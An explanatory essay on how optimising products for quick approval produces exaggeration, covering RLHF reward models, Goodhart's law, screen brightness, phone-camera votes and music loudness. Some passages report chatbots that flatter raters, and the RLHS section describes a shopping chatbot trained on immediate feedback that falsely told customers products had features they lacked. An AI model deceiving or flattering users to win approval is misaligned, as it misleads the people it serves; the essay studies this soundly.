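# Optimising products for short-term user approval, and why it produces exaggerated outputs

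## How a small preference in quick comparisons becomes a large change in the product

Companies often optimise products for short-term approval by making several versions, showing them to people briefly and keeping the one people favour. They use this method, or something close to it, to make screens, phone cameras, recorded music, social media feeds, image generators and chatbots. Each round may change the product only a little, and each change may please more people than it annoys. People tend to complain about the accumulated result, such as pictures that are too vivid, records that are too loud and chatbots that flatter. Whether the method is to blame depends on how closely people's quick choices match the ones they would make after living with the product.

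### The selection loop

Designers make variants of the current product and show them to users, usually for seconds or minutes. They count some sign of approval, keep the variant that gets the most, then repeat the process starting from that variant.

An *approval signal* is any quick sign that a user likes an output, such as a vote, a click, a thumbs-up or a purchase in a shop. A *quick comparison* is a choice between two versions made in seconds or minutes, usually side by side. A person's *considered preference* is what they would choose after long use or on reflection. Considered preferences are slow and expensive to collect, so companies use approval signals as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Often no user sees both versions, as in an *A/B test*, where a company gives two versions to random groups of users and compares a metric such as clicks or time spent.

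Chatbot developers use most of these formats. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, shows ChatGPT offering two answers side by side, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous models, and a research demo with up and down votes. Developers of image models usually let users pick one image from several.

### From choices to scores

To work out how far such a loop will carry a product, one needs a link between liking and choosing. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every version a score s. The chance that a person picks A over B is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

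P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

A *reward model* learns from human choices to predict which output a person would prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and engineers adjust the reward model until its scores, put through the formula above, make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *Preference training* then adjusts a generative model (a model that produces text or images) so that its outputs score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generative model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more frequent, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.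 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generative model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A narrow preference among raters can become a total one in the product. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher score, and a system that maximises the score then produces that answer every time. The usual penalty softens this, but it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour rather than towards the raters' 51-to-49 split. An A/B test with a keep-the-winner rule has a similar effect, because everyone gets the winning version even if it won narrowly.

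Even a small preference can change a generator's output substantially when it is applied over many rounds. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop modelled on the image service Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. At least one public dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. In their model, users pick from each batch by the Bradley-Terry rule, which makes higher-scoring pictures more likely to be chosen, and each new generator learns from the previous round's picks. When the batches are very large, each round multiplies an output's relative frequency by the exponential of its score. If two kinds of picture start out equally common and their scores differ by 0.4, the favoured kind makes up 60% of the output after one round, 88%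 after five and 98% after ten. Smaller batches slow this change but lead to the same result. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if preferences stay fixed and the generator learns only from picks, the average score rises to the highest level available at the start and the variation in scores vanishes. Mixing real data back in at every round limits how far the generator can move from where it began.

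None of this is a fault if the scores accurately reflect what people want, because the loop is meant to find what people want and supply more of it.

### A worked example: brightness

Let x be the brightness of a screen and n the level people are used to, with n = 1 at the start. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a measurement. Considered value falls away on either side of the familiar level:

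V(x) = −10(x − n)²

In a quick comparison, brightness also catches the eye, which adds a bonus of 4x. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about people who rate chatbot answers, gives two reasons to expect something like this bonus. Raters short of time may rely on superficial features, and when an output has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever dimension stands out.

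The quick score is therefore −10(x − n)² + 4x. Its slope, −20(x − n) + 4, is zero at x = n + 0.2, so when n = 1, a brightness of 1.2 scores highest. Compared with a screen at 1.0, it loses 0.4 points of value but gains 0.8 points of bonus. That gives it a net lead of 0.4, and about 60% of shoppers pick it. After months at home, the bonus no longer applies, so the brighter screen trails by 0.4 and only about 40% would choose it.

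A company that raises the level in steps of 0.1 would notice nothing odd. The screen at 1.1 beats 1.0 with 57% of the choices, 1.2 beats 1.1 with 52.5%, and 1.3 loses to 1.2 with 47.5%. With n fixed, the company stops at 1.2. This is called *overshoot*, where the product settles at a fixed level beyond the one people prefer on consideration. A reward model trained on shop choices would not help, because even a perfectly accurate one would reproduce the bonus.

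Now let people get used to what they buy, so that n moves halfway to each new product.

| Round | Product if n stays at 1.0 | Familiar level before launch, if n moves | Product if n moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

In this second series, called *escalation*, the product keeps climbing round after round, and nothing in the arithmetic stops it. Escalation is also harder to detect by asking people. After the tenth launch the familiar level is 2.0, and users who have settled in would choose 2.1 over 2.0 about 47.5% of the time, which looks like mild indifference. They would reject the original screen almost unanimously, and someone still used to 1.0 would reject the new one just as firmly. Surveys of current users can therefore miss an escalation that is clear from the record of the products.

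Competition can also cause escalation, but only if a screen's bonus depends on outshining the one next to it. In this example the scores add up, so 1.2 is the best choice whatever the neighbouring screen looks like.

A product with a selection loop may overshoot, escalate or do neither. If exaggeration gets no bonus in quick comparisons, the version that wins them is also the one people prefer after more thought. A level that rose once and stayed there is evidence of overshoot at most. To show escalation, we need a rise that continues over many releases and some reason to think that habit or rivalry drives it, since better technology could produce the same rise.

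*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds changing tastes to the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied. Its users are simulated, and after each round their taste shifts slightly towards the average of what the model produces. In one experiment the model drew ten kinds of picture. When users began by liking aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds; when they began by liking cats, the output shifted to cats instead. Varying how fast tastes changed did not remove this lock-in, as one would expect, since the loop already narrows when tastes are fixed. When tastes change, however, the simulated users also end up wanting exactly what they get. When ordinary photographs made up 90% of each training batch, the ten kinds kept close to equal shares whichever taste the users started with.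 The output in this experiment could only settle on one of ten options, whereas a quality like brightness has more room to keep increasing.

This problem is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people select hard on the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart and describes four mechanisms behind it. The brightness example fits the "extremal" mechanism. The shop score and the considered value rise together up to 1.0, but selection then pushes the product into a range where they no longer do. Another mechanism, "causal", covers features that accompany quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, selecting for length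 makes answers longer without making them better. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews formal work in which the law holds or fails depending on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the measure's error.

### Comparing outputs and comparing worlds

The software researcher Linus Lee, writing about image generators, notes that raters pick the better of two pictures, but a developer who trains on their answers is choosing between two models, and so between two whole collections of pictures that people will have to live among. Someone might prefer the more detailed picture in every pair and still dislike a world in which all pictures are as detailed as they can be. Developers rely on judgements of single pictures because there are far too many possible collections for raters to compare directly.

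Unlike the shopper who misjudges a screen in the brightness example, Lee's raters need not misjudge anything. They could still agree with every choice after a year's reflection, and the collection could still be worse than the one it replaced, because raters can't see the variety of a whole collection in a single pair. Rating single outputs more slowly or carefully would not reduce this problem.

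Some evidence supports this pattern. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made them more alike. It also cites a finding that raters tend to prefer answers the untrained model was already likely to produce, even when the answers are equally correct, which would favour conventional answers. But in the paper's own experiments, which used ordinary fine-tuning on example texts, models could come out too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset. A narrower collection is also a problem only if people mind. Lee argues from experience that they do, but the claim needs a test in which people judge collections.

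### Whether quick choices simply reveal what people like

A sceptic could accept all the arithmetic but deny that the bonus exists. Perhaps people who pick the brighter screen want a brighter screen, and critics with other tastes invented the "considered" value. This objection assumes that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call *revealed preference*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, find this assumption throughout the design of online platforms, including in how A/B tests are interpreted.

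In one model of engagement, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. If the impulsive side plays no part, longer sessions mean happier users. If it does, longer sessions can be misleading. A party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want a refill, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely refill it. Whether a platform is more like the chips or the salad depends on its content, and a company cannot tell which from engagement figures alone. Even a company that cares only about its users' happiness can therefore make them worse off.

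There is some evidence that a quick signal can carry information about the longer run. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that "Love" reactions to chatbot answers correlate positively with long-term retention, meaning that users keep coming back. The same paper warns that a reward model built on those reactions would over-weight positive tone if used alone. Retention is also only a measure of behaviour, and people can keep returning to things that aren't good for them.

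The deciding evidence would come from having the same people judge the same versions quickly and again after use, then comparing the two rankings. If every version loses a point after a month, the quick winner is still the right one to ship. Only a reversal in the ranking shows that the quick comparison picked the wrong product. Assigning the versions at random would help, since people who chose a product may defend their choice. To study escalation, one would also want judges who are not yet used to the newest version.

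Studies of this sort are rare. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their everyday chatbot conversations immediately and again after an average of 44 hours, usually after a related email had suggested some follow-through. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with both ratings and rose in 8. Trust was the only one of five dimensions with a statistically significant drop, and only just (p = .045). With so few people, this is weak evidence at most, and the study cannot show a reversal in preference because nobody rated competing versions.

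*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customer in both cases. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots to shop for an item that had to meet a set requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the service on a five-point scale, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards, while the other scored 3.69 and 3.71. A company that saw only the first ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal or released the worse one.

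So quick approval and later judgement can differ widely. But these participants changed their minds because they learned that the first chatbot had falsely told them that products had certain features. A shopper looking at a bright screen can already see how bright it is, so this result doesn't show whether people tire of that brightness at home.

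## Brightness in screens and phone photographs

The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee has held several public votes on phone cameras, in which people choose between two photographs without knowing which phones took them. The early votes were knockout tournaments. In 2019, for example, he photographed one scene with 16 phones and posted the photographs in pairs on Twitter and Instagram. The phone with more votes in each pair went through to the next round, which used a new scene.

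Brownlee's followers mostly voted for the brighter photo. Business Insider India's *A top YouTuber did a 'blind' test* (2018) quoted him as saying after the first vote, in 2018, that the "brighter, more saturated, more punchy-contrasty photo" had won nine times out of ten. Apple's iPhone XS lost to a BlackBerry in the opening round. Samsung's Galaxy Note 10+ won the 2019 test, which drew about four million votes on Instagram and two million on Twitter. PetaPixel's *Annual ‘Blind Smartphone Test’ Proves that the Brighter Photo Always Wins Online* attributed the win to brightness, and added that most reviewers thought rival phones from Google and Apple took better pictures in many situations. Brownlee concluded that people who see two otherwise similar photographs side by side will pick the brighter one.

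The 2020 test, which compared 20 phones and drew more than 10 million votes, complicated this. According to PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You*, Brownlee now thought people preferred slightly stronger colour when two pictures were equally bright. He also suspected that iPhones kept losing in the first round because of a bluish tint.

Extra exposure could also lose votes. In one pairing, the iPhone 12 Pro Max captured Brownlee's face well but turned the sky behind him almost white. The winner, a OnePlus phone, kept some blue in the sky but left his face and clothes too dark. 9to5Mac's *Here’s why I disagree with the voters* suggests that most people noticed the sky and voted without studying the rest, though this is one columnist's guess. If so, they behaved like the chatbot raters who judge a mixed answer by whichever quality stands out.

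A knockout between 16 phones takes 15 matches, and one between 20 phones takes 19, so the millions of votes compared very few pairs of photographs. The votes show which photograph people preferred in each pair but not why, because phones differ in colour, contrast and sharpness as well as brightness. Brownlee called the exercise "kind of the opposite of a scientific test". The voters were people who follow him and chose to take part, and they saw copies that social media apps had compressed. In the 2020 final, the two photographs looked different on Twitter and Instagram, and the votes on the two sites differed noticeably.

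By the 2023 vote, Brownlee had dropped the knockout format. Visitors to a website chose between pairs of photographs from 20 phones, taken in daylight, low light and portrait mode. He ranked the phones with the Elo system from chess, which raises or lowers a phone's score after each win or loss, as Android Central's *Google Pixels and foldables shine in MKBHD's blind smartphone camera test* explains. No phone dropped out after one loss, so this gave a full ranking for each scene.

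Brightness played a smaller role in the more than 20 million votes reported in *What Smartphone Has the Best Camera in 2024?* (Bradley, 2024). Google's Pixel 7a, a cheaper model, came first overall. The iPhone 15 came last in daylight with a much darker photograph than the others, but at night the pictures below the top four tended to be artificially bright, with odd halos around objects. Voters therefore marked down both the dark photograph and pictures that software had brightened too far.

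People can therefore reject exaggeration in a quick comparison when it visibly damages the photograph. Brownlee did not ask the same voters again, so the votes do not show whether people would later regret the brighter photographs they chose.

### Brightness and colour in the laboratory

Researchers can change a picture's brightness while keeping the scene the same, which removes much of the uncertainty about Brownlee's pairs. In 2014, Hanhart, Korshunov and Ebrahimi tested four levels of peak luminance in *Subjective Evaluation of Higher Dynamic Range Video*. Peak luminance is the most light a screen gives off at its brightest point, measured in candelas per square metre, or *nits*. The levels were 100 nits, common for studio reference monitors; 400, typical of good consumer televisions at the time; 1,000, which only some very expensive sets reached; and 4,000, the limit of a Dolby prototype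 display.

Twenty-one viewers watched eight clips of about 20 seconds each. Two versions of a clip played side by side, and the viewers said which they preferred, if either. They saw every pairing of the four brightness levels, and the brighter version won most of the time. The researchers turned the choices into scores with a method close to the Bradley-Terry rule, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They counted each tie as half a vote for each version. For a clip of sparklers, for example, 11 people preferred 1,000 nits to 400 and the other 10 had no preference. The brighter version therefore got 16 of the 21 votes, or 76%, which taken alone puts it about 0.7 points ahead.

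Across all the clips, scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of peak luminance, so multiplying the luminance by a given factor adds about the same amount of liking from any starting level. Going from 100 to 400 nits should raise liking about as much as going from 1,000 to 4,000, because both are fourfold increases, although the second adds ten times as many nits. The step from 400 to 1,000 is only a factor of 2.5, and most of the ties fell there. For some clips the gains began to shrink at higher levels, but 4,000 nits still scored highest. In a second test, 20 people compared each level with the 4,000-nit version and had to choose one, and they too favoured higher peaks.

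This is good evidence that viewers prefer brighter video in quick comparisons. It is weaker evidence about brightness alone, because the researchers held the black level fixed, so a higher peak also meant a wider range between dark and light. Professional colourists prepared the 4,000-nit version by hand, and software produced the dimmer ones from it, which may have given the brightest version an advantage. Dolby supplied the display and the clips. The researchers also expected screens well above 4,000 nits to be uncomfortable to watch, so preference presumably falls beyond some brightness, but they did not find that point.

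*Perceptual Impact of Peak Luminance and Contrast in Direct View HDR Display* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how easily people notice a loss of brightness, rather than whether they prefer brighter screens. Twelve people watched a reference video at 1,000 nits with very high contrast, followed by two altered versions, and had to choose the version *closer to the reference* in brightness and contrast. The paper describes the results as user preference, but a participant who found the reference glaring would still have had to choose the version that resembled it most.

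Researchers have found the strength of colour that people rate highest. In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) multiplied the *chroma* (colour strength) of every pixel in pictures of natural scenes, leaving lightness and hue unchanged. In other versions they shifted the hue instead. Ten people rated each picture once for quality and once for naturalness. Both ratings fell when the hues moved away from the original. When the colours became stronger, the ratings diverged slightly, and people gave higher quality ratings to pictures they also judged somewhat unnatural.

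De Ridder's follow-up study, *Naturalness and Image Quality* (1996), used pictures at several levels of lightness. Ratings of both quality and naturalness always rose as colour got stronger, peaked and then fell. The gap between the two ratings was clearest at a picture's original lightness and smallest in the darkest versions.

The gap between quality and naturalness scores is small. In 2009, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues repeated the test with 20 people, two scenes and six strengths of colour in *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*. Quality scored highest at 1.2 times the original chroma, and naturalness at the original level. The change in this gap with colour strength was not statistically significant for flat pictures (p = .891). It was significant for stereoscopic pictures, but accounted for only about a thousandth of the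 variation in the scores.

A company that kept whichever version got the best quality rating would stop at colours a little stronger than natural, as in the brightness example when the familiar level stays fixed. Whether this is overshoot depends on what people would choose later, which these studies didn't measure. They measured naturalness, and people may not prefer the natural picture even on reflection. Kuijsters and colleagues suggest that stronger colours make objects easier to tell apart, and that people value a picture for being useful as well as lifelike. If so, the benefit of the extra colour could last long after the first glance.

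### What viewers choose when they control the screen

In *Video Viewing Preferences for HDR Displays Under Varying Ambient Illumination* (2009), Rempel, Heidrich and colleagues investigated whether the appeal of extra brightness and contrast fades with longer viewing. They started from the "demo modes" on televisions and camcorders, which exaggerate colour and volume to impress people in a showroom but are poorly suited to extended use.

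They used an earlier Dolby prototype that could also reach 4,000 nits, about eight times as bright as a typical LCD television of the time. In the first experiment, ten people each watched five films of about 90 minutes on separate days, in rooms ranging from dark to dimly lit. In the second, 17 people watched three 22-minute episodes of the sitcom *Friends*, one in the dark, one at 70 lux and one at 700 lux, which is somewhat brighter than a typical office. All participants could adjust brightness and contrast at any time.

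The researchers also made sure that people didn't forget about the controls. If a viewer left them alone for three minutes, the system halved the range of settings the viewer had been using and moved the picture to the opposite end of the new range. The viewer then had to readjust the picture, and the repeated corrections approached a preferred level. The researchers took each person's last setting in each session as the preference.

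When viewers rated symptoms of strain, such as headache and blurred vision, on a scale from 0 to 10, more than 95% of the ratings were zero and none was above 2. All the viewers set the contrast close to its maximum, and most chose more brightness than a conventional television could produce.

The paper gives the chosen brightness as the luminance of the median pixel, meaning the level that half of the picture elements in the episodes fell below. To compare this with the peak levels that manufacturers quote, one needs the median pixel's value, which was 47 on a scale where white is 255. Video stores light on a curve, so a pixel's share of the peak is its fraction of the scale raised to the power 2.2:

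share of peak = (47 / 255)^2.2 ≈ 0.0242

In the dark, the median pixel gave off 37.3 nits at the typical viewer's chosen setting, and at 700 lux it gave off 67.7. Dividing by the share gives the peaks:

dark room: 37.3 / 0.0242 ≈ 1,540 nits

bright room: 67.7 / 0.0242 ≈ 2,800 nits

Viewers chose peak brightness levels of roughly 1,500 nits in the dark and 2,800 in a bright room, at a time when televisions rarely went above 500. Most of an episode is far darker than white, so the picture would have looked less extreme than these numbers sound, and much dimmer than a blank white page at 1,500 nits.

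The typical brightness setting was the same at 70 lux as in the dark, and it rose by a factor of only 1.8 when the room light increased tenfold, from 70 to 700 lux. People also differed widely, especially in the dark. Viewers aged 36 and over chose about twice the brightness that younger ones did. Some people chose the maximum, so the display's limit may have held their choices down. The researchers excluded two of the 17 viewers from this analysis because those two used the controls very differently from the others. One of them had set the brightness near the maximum in every room.

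Viewers made fewer changes as a session went on, and in the example plotted in the paper, the viewer kept returning to the same level after the system had moved the picture away from it. If brightness appealed only in the showroom, people should have turned it down once the novelty wore off. A manufacturer who raised the peak from 500 nits to 1,000 because shoppers liked it would have been moving towards what these viewers chose over a whole episode.

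Comparing this result with the one from Hanhart and colleagues doesn't show whether the appeal of extra brightness fades with longer viewing. People liked 4,000 nits best in a 20-second comparison and chose 1,500 to 2,800 nits over a longer viewing, but too much else differs between the two experiments.

| | Hanhart and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Two 20-second clips side by side | One picture for 22 or about 90 minutes |
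| Task | Choose the better clip | Adjust brightness and contrast |
| Footage | High dynamic range video that colourists prepared for 4,000 nits | Ordinary DVDs |
| What a higher peak does | Widens the range of light, while software tries to preserve the overall look | Brightens the whole picture in proportion |
| Favoured peak | 4,000 nits, the highest on offer | Roughly 1,500 nits in the dark and 2,800 in a bright room |

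The last and most important difference is how the footage was brightened. Rempel and colleagues multiplied the brightness of ordinary footage, so a viewer who wanted brighter highlights had to accept brighter walls and faces too. That alone could explain why people chose less than 4,000 nits. Rempel and colleagues suspected that their viewers would have chosen a higher brightness with true high dynamic range footage.

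An evening is also a short time compared with the years people keep a television. Each time the system changed the picture, it gave the viewer a fresh contrast, so the settings may not match those of someone who had watched the screen for a month without such changes. Dolby, which sells technology for bright displays, supported the research, and two of the paper's four authors listed Dolby Canada as an affiliation. Even so, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a considered preference for brightness, and it gives no sign that people want dimmer screens than those sold in 2009.

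### Shop modes and default settings

Televisions usually come with several presets, which are ready-made combinations of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, so makers don't have to choose one brightness for everybody. Some sets also have a separate mode for shops. One manual on ManualsOnline describes a Home Mode, which saves energy and makes the picture darker, and a brighter Retail Mode, which may use more power than the American ENERGY STAR label permits. Many sets also have a preset called Cinema or Movie for people who want a picture closer to what the film-maker intended.

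Even among these calmer presets, a dim picture does badly in a side-by-side test. In 2025, twelve TechRadar staff compared four expensive televisions with the logos covered for the site's *Flagship OLED TV showdown*. They each cast one vote per round, with the sets in their Cinema or Movie presets for four rounds and in Standard for a fifth, on sport. Samsung and LG tied on 24 votes, Panasonic got 10 and Sony got 2, which TechRadar attributed mainly to the Sony's lack of brightness. The site's full review had given the same Sony four and a half stars out of five. Reviewers spend longer with a television and look for different things, so this is only a hint that a quick vote can miss qualities that show up in use.

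The brightest picture sometimes lost. For a dark scene from *The Batman*, several people called the LG too bright, and it got one vote out of twelve. In the round that tested an old DVD, the LG had the brightest picture and got all twelve votes, though the panel also praised its detail. Samsung got none in that round because its Cinema preset for ordinary video keeps the brightness at 18 out of 50. How bright a set looks in such a test therefore depends a good deal on its maker's default settings.

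Governments have an interest in default settings because brighter screens use more electricity. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2021* (2019) sets energy-related design requirements for electronic displays. Testers measure a display's power use in what the law calls its "normal configuration". A European Commission draft defined this as the setting the manufacturer recommends in the set-up menu, or the factory setting for the product's intended use.

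A manufacturer could make this test easy to pass by shipping a very dim default, so the regulation sets a minimum brightness for the normal configuration. It does not limit the brightest mode. In a room lit at 100 lux, white must reach at least 220 nits in the normal configuration, or 150 on a screen meant for one person sitting close. A maker may set it lower only if white still reaches 65% of what the same screen produces in its brightest mode. A television that reaches 300 nits at its brightest could therefore ship with a default of 195.

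By 2017, ENERGY STAR, a voluntary but coveted label in the United States, had influenced the default picture settings on televisions. Most sets started in an energy-saving preset, often called Standard (*CTA Unhappy with New ENERGY STAR Proposal for TVs*, 2017). Earlier rules also required an on-screen notice when someone left the certified settings (*Energy Star Certification for TV*, Sound & Vision). Some defaults were so dim that owners brightened them, and the sets then used much more power than their test results suggested.

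Version 9 of the label's requirements deals with this by calling for tests of three presets: the default for ordinary video, the brightest for ordinary video and the default for high dynamic range video. The chip maker Power Integrations reports that a power cap discourages overly bright sets and that other rules discourage overly dim defaults.

These rules are about energy, not what people would prefer after a month, but they help to separate the picture shown in the shop from the one the buyer sees at home. If a shop mode wins the sale and the set then starts in Standard, the exaggerated picture has helped sell the television without the buyer having to live with it. For televisions, this seems a more useful remedy than trying to stop shoppers from liking bright screens. However, it depends on a good default, and the owners who turned up their dim sets evidently disagreed with the manufacturer's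 choice.

### The reaction to Sony's camera assistant

A photograph is harder to correct than a television because once a phone has overexposed a sky, the detail is lost. In May 2026, Sony promoted its Xperia 1 VIII phone with a feature called AI Camera Assistant. Sony describes it as recognising the subject, scene and weather, then suggesting adjustments to colour, exposure, background blur and lens. The company posted pairs of pictures on X, each showing an original and a version that followed one of the suggestions.

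The suggested versions were far brighter, and people ridiculed them. PetaPixel's *Sony Xperia AI Camera Assistant Ads Are Getting Ripped Apart* (2026) describes an absurdly bright portrait, a flower picture whose shadows had turned black, and a sandwich so pale that the lens looked fogged. The reviewer found little wrong with any of the originals. Brownlee also mocked the suggested versions with a *Simpsons* meme.

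People compared pairs of photographs on social media, much as they had in Brownlee's votes, but this time they attacked the brighter ones. Both reactions make sense if liking for brightness follows an inverted U, as liking for colour does. Brightening a picture helps when it is a little dark, but Sony brightened pictures that were already well exposed and went well past the peak. People needed only a glance to see the problem, which is a point in favour of quick comparisons. It also suggests that a company which tested these examples on ordinary users would have dropped them. But nobody counted votes, and people who dislike a picture have more reason to post about it than people who think it is fine.

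The feature may be better than its advertising. Sony replied the next day that the assistant does not edit finished photographs but offers four settings, which the user can accept or ignore. Android Authority's *Sony's explanation for its embarrassing AI photos just leaves more questions* (2026) describes the new examples in this reply as better looking and no longer washed out. PetaPixel reports that a journalist from The Verge also recalled seeing better results at a briefing.

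Some critics saw the pictures as the extreme of a wider trend. 9to5Google's *Sony’s awful ‘AI Camera Assistant’ for Xperia is the final boss* complains that many phones now sharpen too much and lift every part of a scene to the same brightness. It describes the result of a similar Google editing tool as more eye-catching but "worse the longer you look at it". PhoneArena's *Apparently the disappointing Xperia 1 VIII camera performance was not a mistake* finds that the newest phones from Google, Samsung and Apple sometimes take worse-looking photographs than models from a few years ago.

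If the critics are right, this would be the best case for escalation in phone cameras, with each maker brightening shadows a little more than the last. So far the claim rests on the impressions of professional phone reviewers. To check it, someone would need to photograph the same scenes with many generations of phones and measure how much each one brightens the shadows. Better technology might still explain part of any increase, because newer phones can recover shadow detail that older ones lost.

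## Loudness in recorded music

Researchers have analysed thousands of commercial music releases going back to the 1960s, but nobody has yet made comparable measurements for phone cameras. They found that recordings became much louder from about 1990. Musicians and engineers call this the *loudness war* because they blame it on record companies trying to outdo each other. A loud recording here means one that sounds louder than others at the same volume setting.

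### How engineers make a recording louder

A digital recording has a maximum signal level, called full scale. Engineers measure other levels in decibels (dB) relative to full scale, and a rise of 6 dB roughly doubles the size of the signal. The peaks of a song, often drum hits, are very short, and how loud the song sounds depends mainly on its average level. Once the peaks reach full scale, an engineer can make the song louder only by bringing the average closer to the peaks.

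*Dynamic range compression* turns down the loudest moments of a track so that the engineer can turn up the whole track. *Limiting* is a severe form of compression that reduces any sound above a chosen level to almost exactly that level.

Suppose a song peaks at 0 dB, the maximum, and averages −14 dB. A limiter holds every peak to −6 dB, which barely changes the average because the peaks are brief. The engineer then turns everything up by 6 dB, which returns the peaks to 0 dB and raises the average to about −8 dB, so the song sounds clearly louder.

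The drum hits used to peak 14 dB above the average level, or about five times its amplitude. Now they peak 8 dB above it, or two and a half times. If a listener turns the new version down until it sounds as loud as the old one, its drum hits reach only half their former height, so the song loses some punch that adjusting the volume can't restore.

*8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) compares releases of Nirvana's "Something in the Way". On one, the average level is almost 18 dB below the highest peak, while the choruses of a 2021 remaster flatten out just under full scale. Pushing the level up can also distort the sound. In *The Loudness War*, the audio researcher Earl Vickers compares two versions of Chris Isaak's "Wicked Game". The 1989 version scores 13 on a scale of dynamic range, while the 2006 remaster scores 7 and has an audible crunch in the bass during the chorus.

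### Why producers try to be slightly louder than their rivals

Songs usually play next to other songs, on the radio or in a playlist, and a track slightly louder than its neighbour can stand out. Vickers analysed the loudness war with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In an invented example of the problem, two producers each decide whether to make a track 3 dB louder. If one track is louder, it gains 2 points and the quieter one loses 2. Any track made louder also loses 1 point of sound quality from the extra limiting.

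| Your choice | Your score if the rival does nothing | Your score if the rival adds 3 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 |
| Add 3 dB | +1 | −1 |

Adding 3 dB leaves a producer one point better off, whatever the rival does. Both producers therefore add it, and each scores −1 instead of the 0 they would have scored if neither had. The tracks are now equally loud again, so adding another 3 dB offers the same reward. This escalation through competition ends only when another step would lower sound quality by more than 2 points.

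Producers only have to believe that loudness helps sales to make records louder, and there is little evidence that it does. Vickers questioned whether louder records sell better, and Croghan (2013), in *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids*, found little evidence either that heavily compressed music sells better or that listeners prefer less compression.

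Hit songs vary a great deal in loudness. Țînț and Drăgulin (2025), in *From Data to Hits*, measured 120 of them in LUFS, a scale of average loudness that allows for how the ear responds to different pitches. One unit equals one decibel, and numbers closer to zero are louder. The hits ranged from −16.9 to −4.2 LUFS. The study had no matching set of flops, so it can't show whether loudness helped, but some quiet recordings still became hits.

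### How much louder records became

Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, found that music grew louder over time in a collection of more than 400,000 tracks covering about half a century. Scientific American's *Is Pop Music Evolving, or Is It Just Getting Louder?* puts the increase at about one decibel every eight years.

In *The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music*, Deruty and Pachet (2015) analysed 7,200 tracks from well-reviewed albums, 150 for each year from 1967 to 2014. Loudness began moving beyond its earlier range around 1990 and peaked in 2007. They estimate that engineers applied more than 3 dB of limiting to 65% of the tracks released after 1994, compared with 33% of the whole collection.

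Țînț and Drăgulin took the top 30 songs from each of four year-end Billboard charts and measured the gap between each song's highest peak and its average loudness. This gap shrinks as engineers apply more compression. Another measure, loudness range, describes slower changes, such as a quiet verse before a loud chorus.

| Chart year | Average loudness (LUFS) | Gap between peak and average (dB) | Loudness range (dB) |
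|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −12.5 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 2000 | about −9.5 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| 2010 | −8.0 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | −8.8 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

The loudness for 2000 was calculated from the other three years and the overall average of −9.7. Between 1990 and 2010 the hits became 4.5 dB louder, making the signal nearly 1.7 times as large. The gap between loudness and peaks shrank by only 3.3 dB because the peaks rose too. A digital file stores separate points along a sound wave, and the smooth wave that a player rebuilds from them can rise above full scale. It did so in 103 of the 120 songs.

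The loudness range hardly changed. Deruty and Pachet likewise found no sign that the loudness war had reduced contrast between quiet and loud passages. The contrasts that shrank were those lasting a fraction of a second, so people who complain that modern songs have no quiet parts are mistaken about what was lost.

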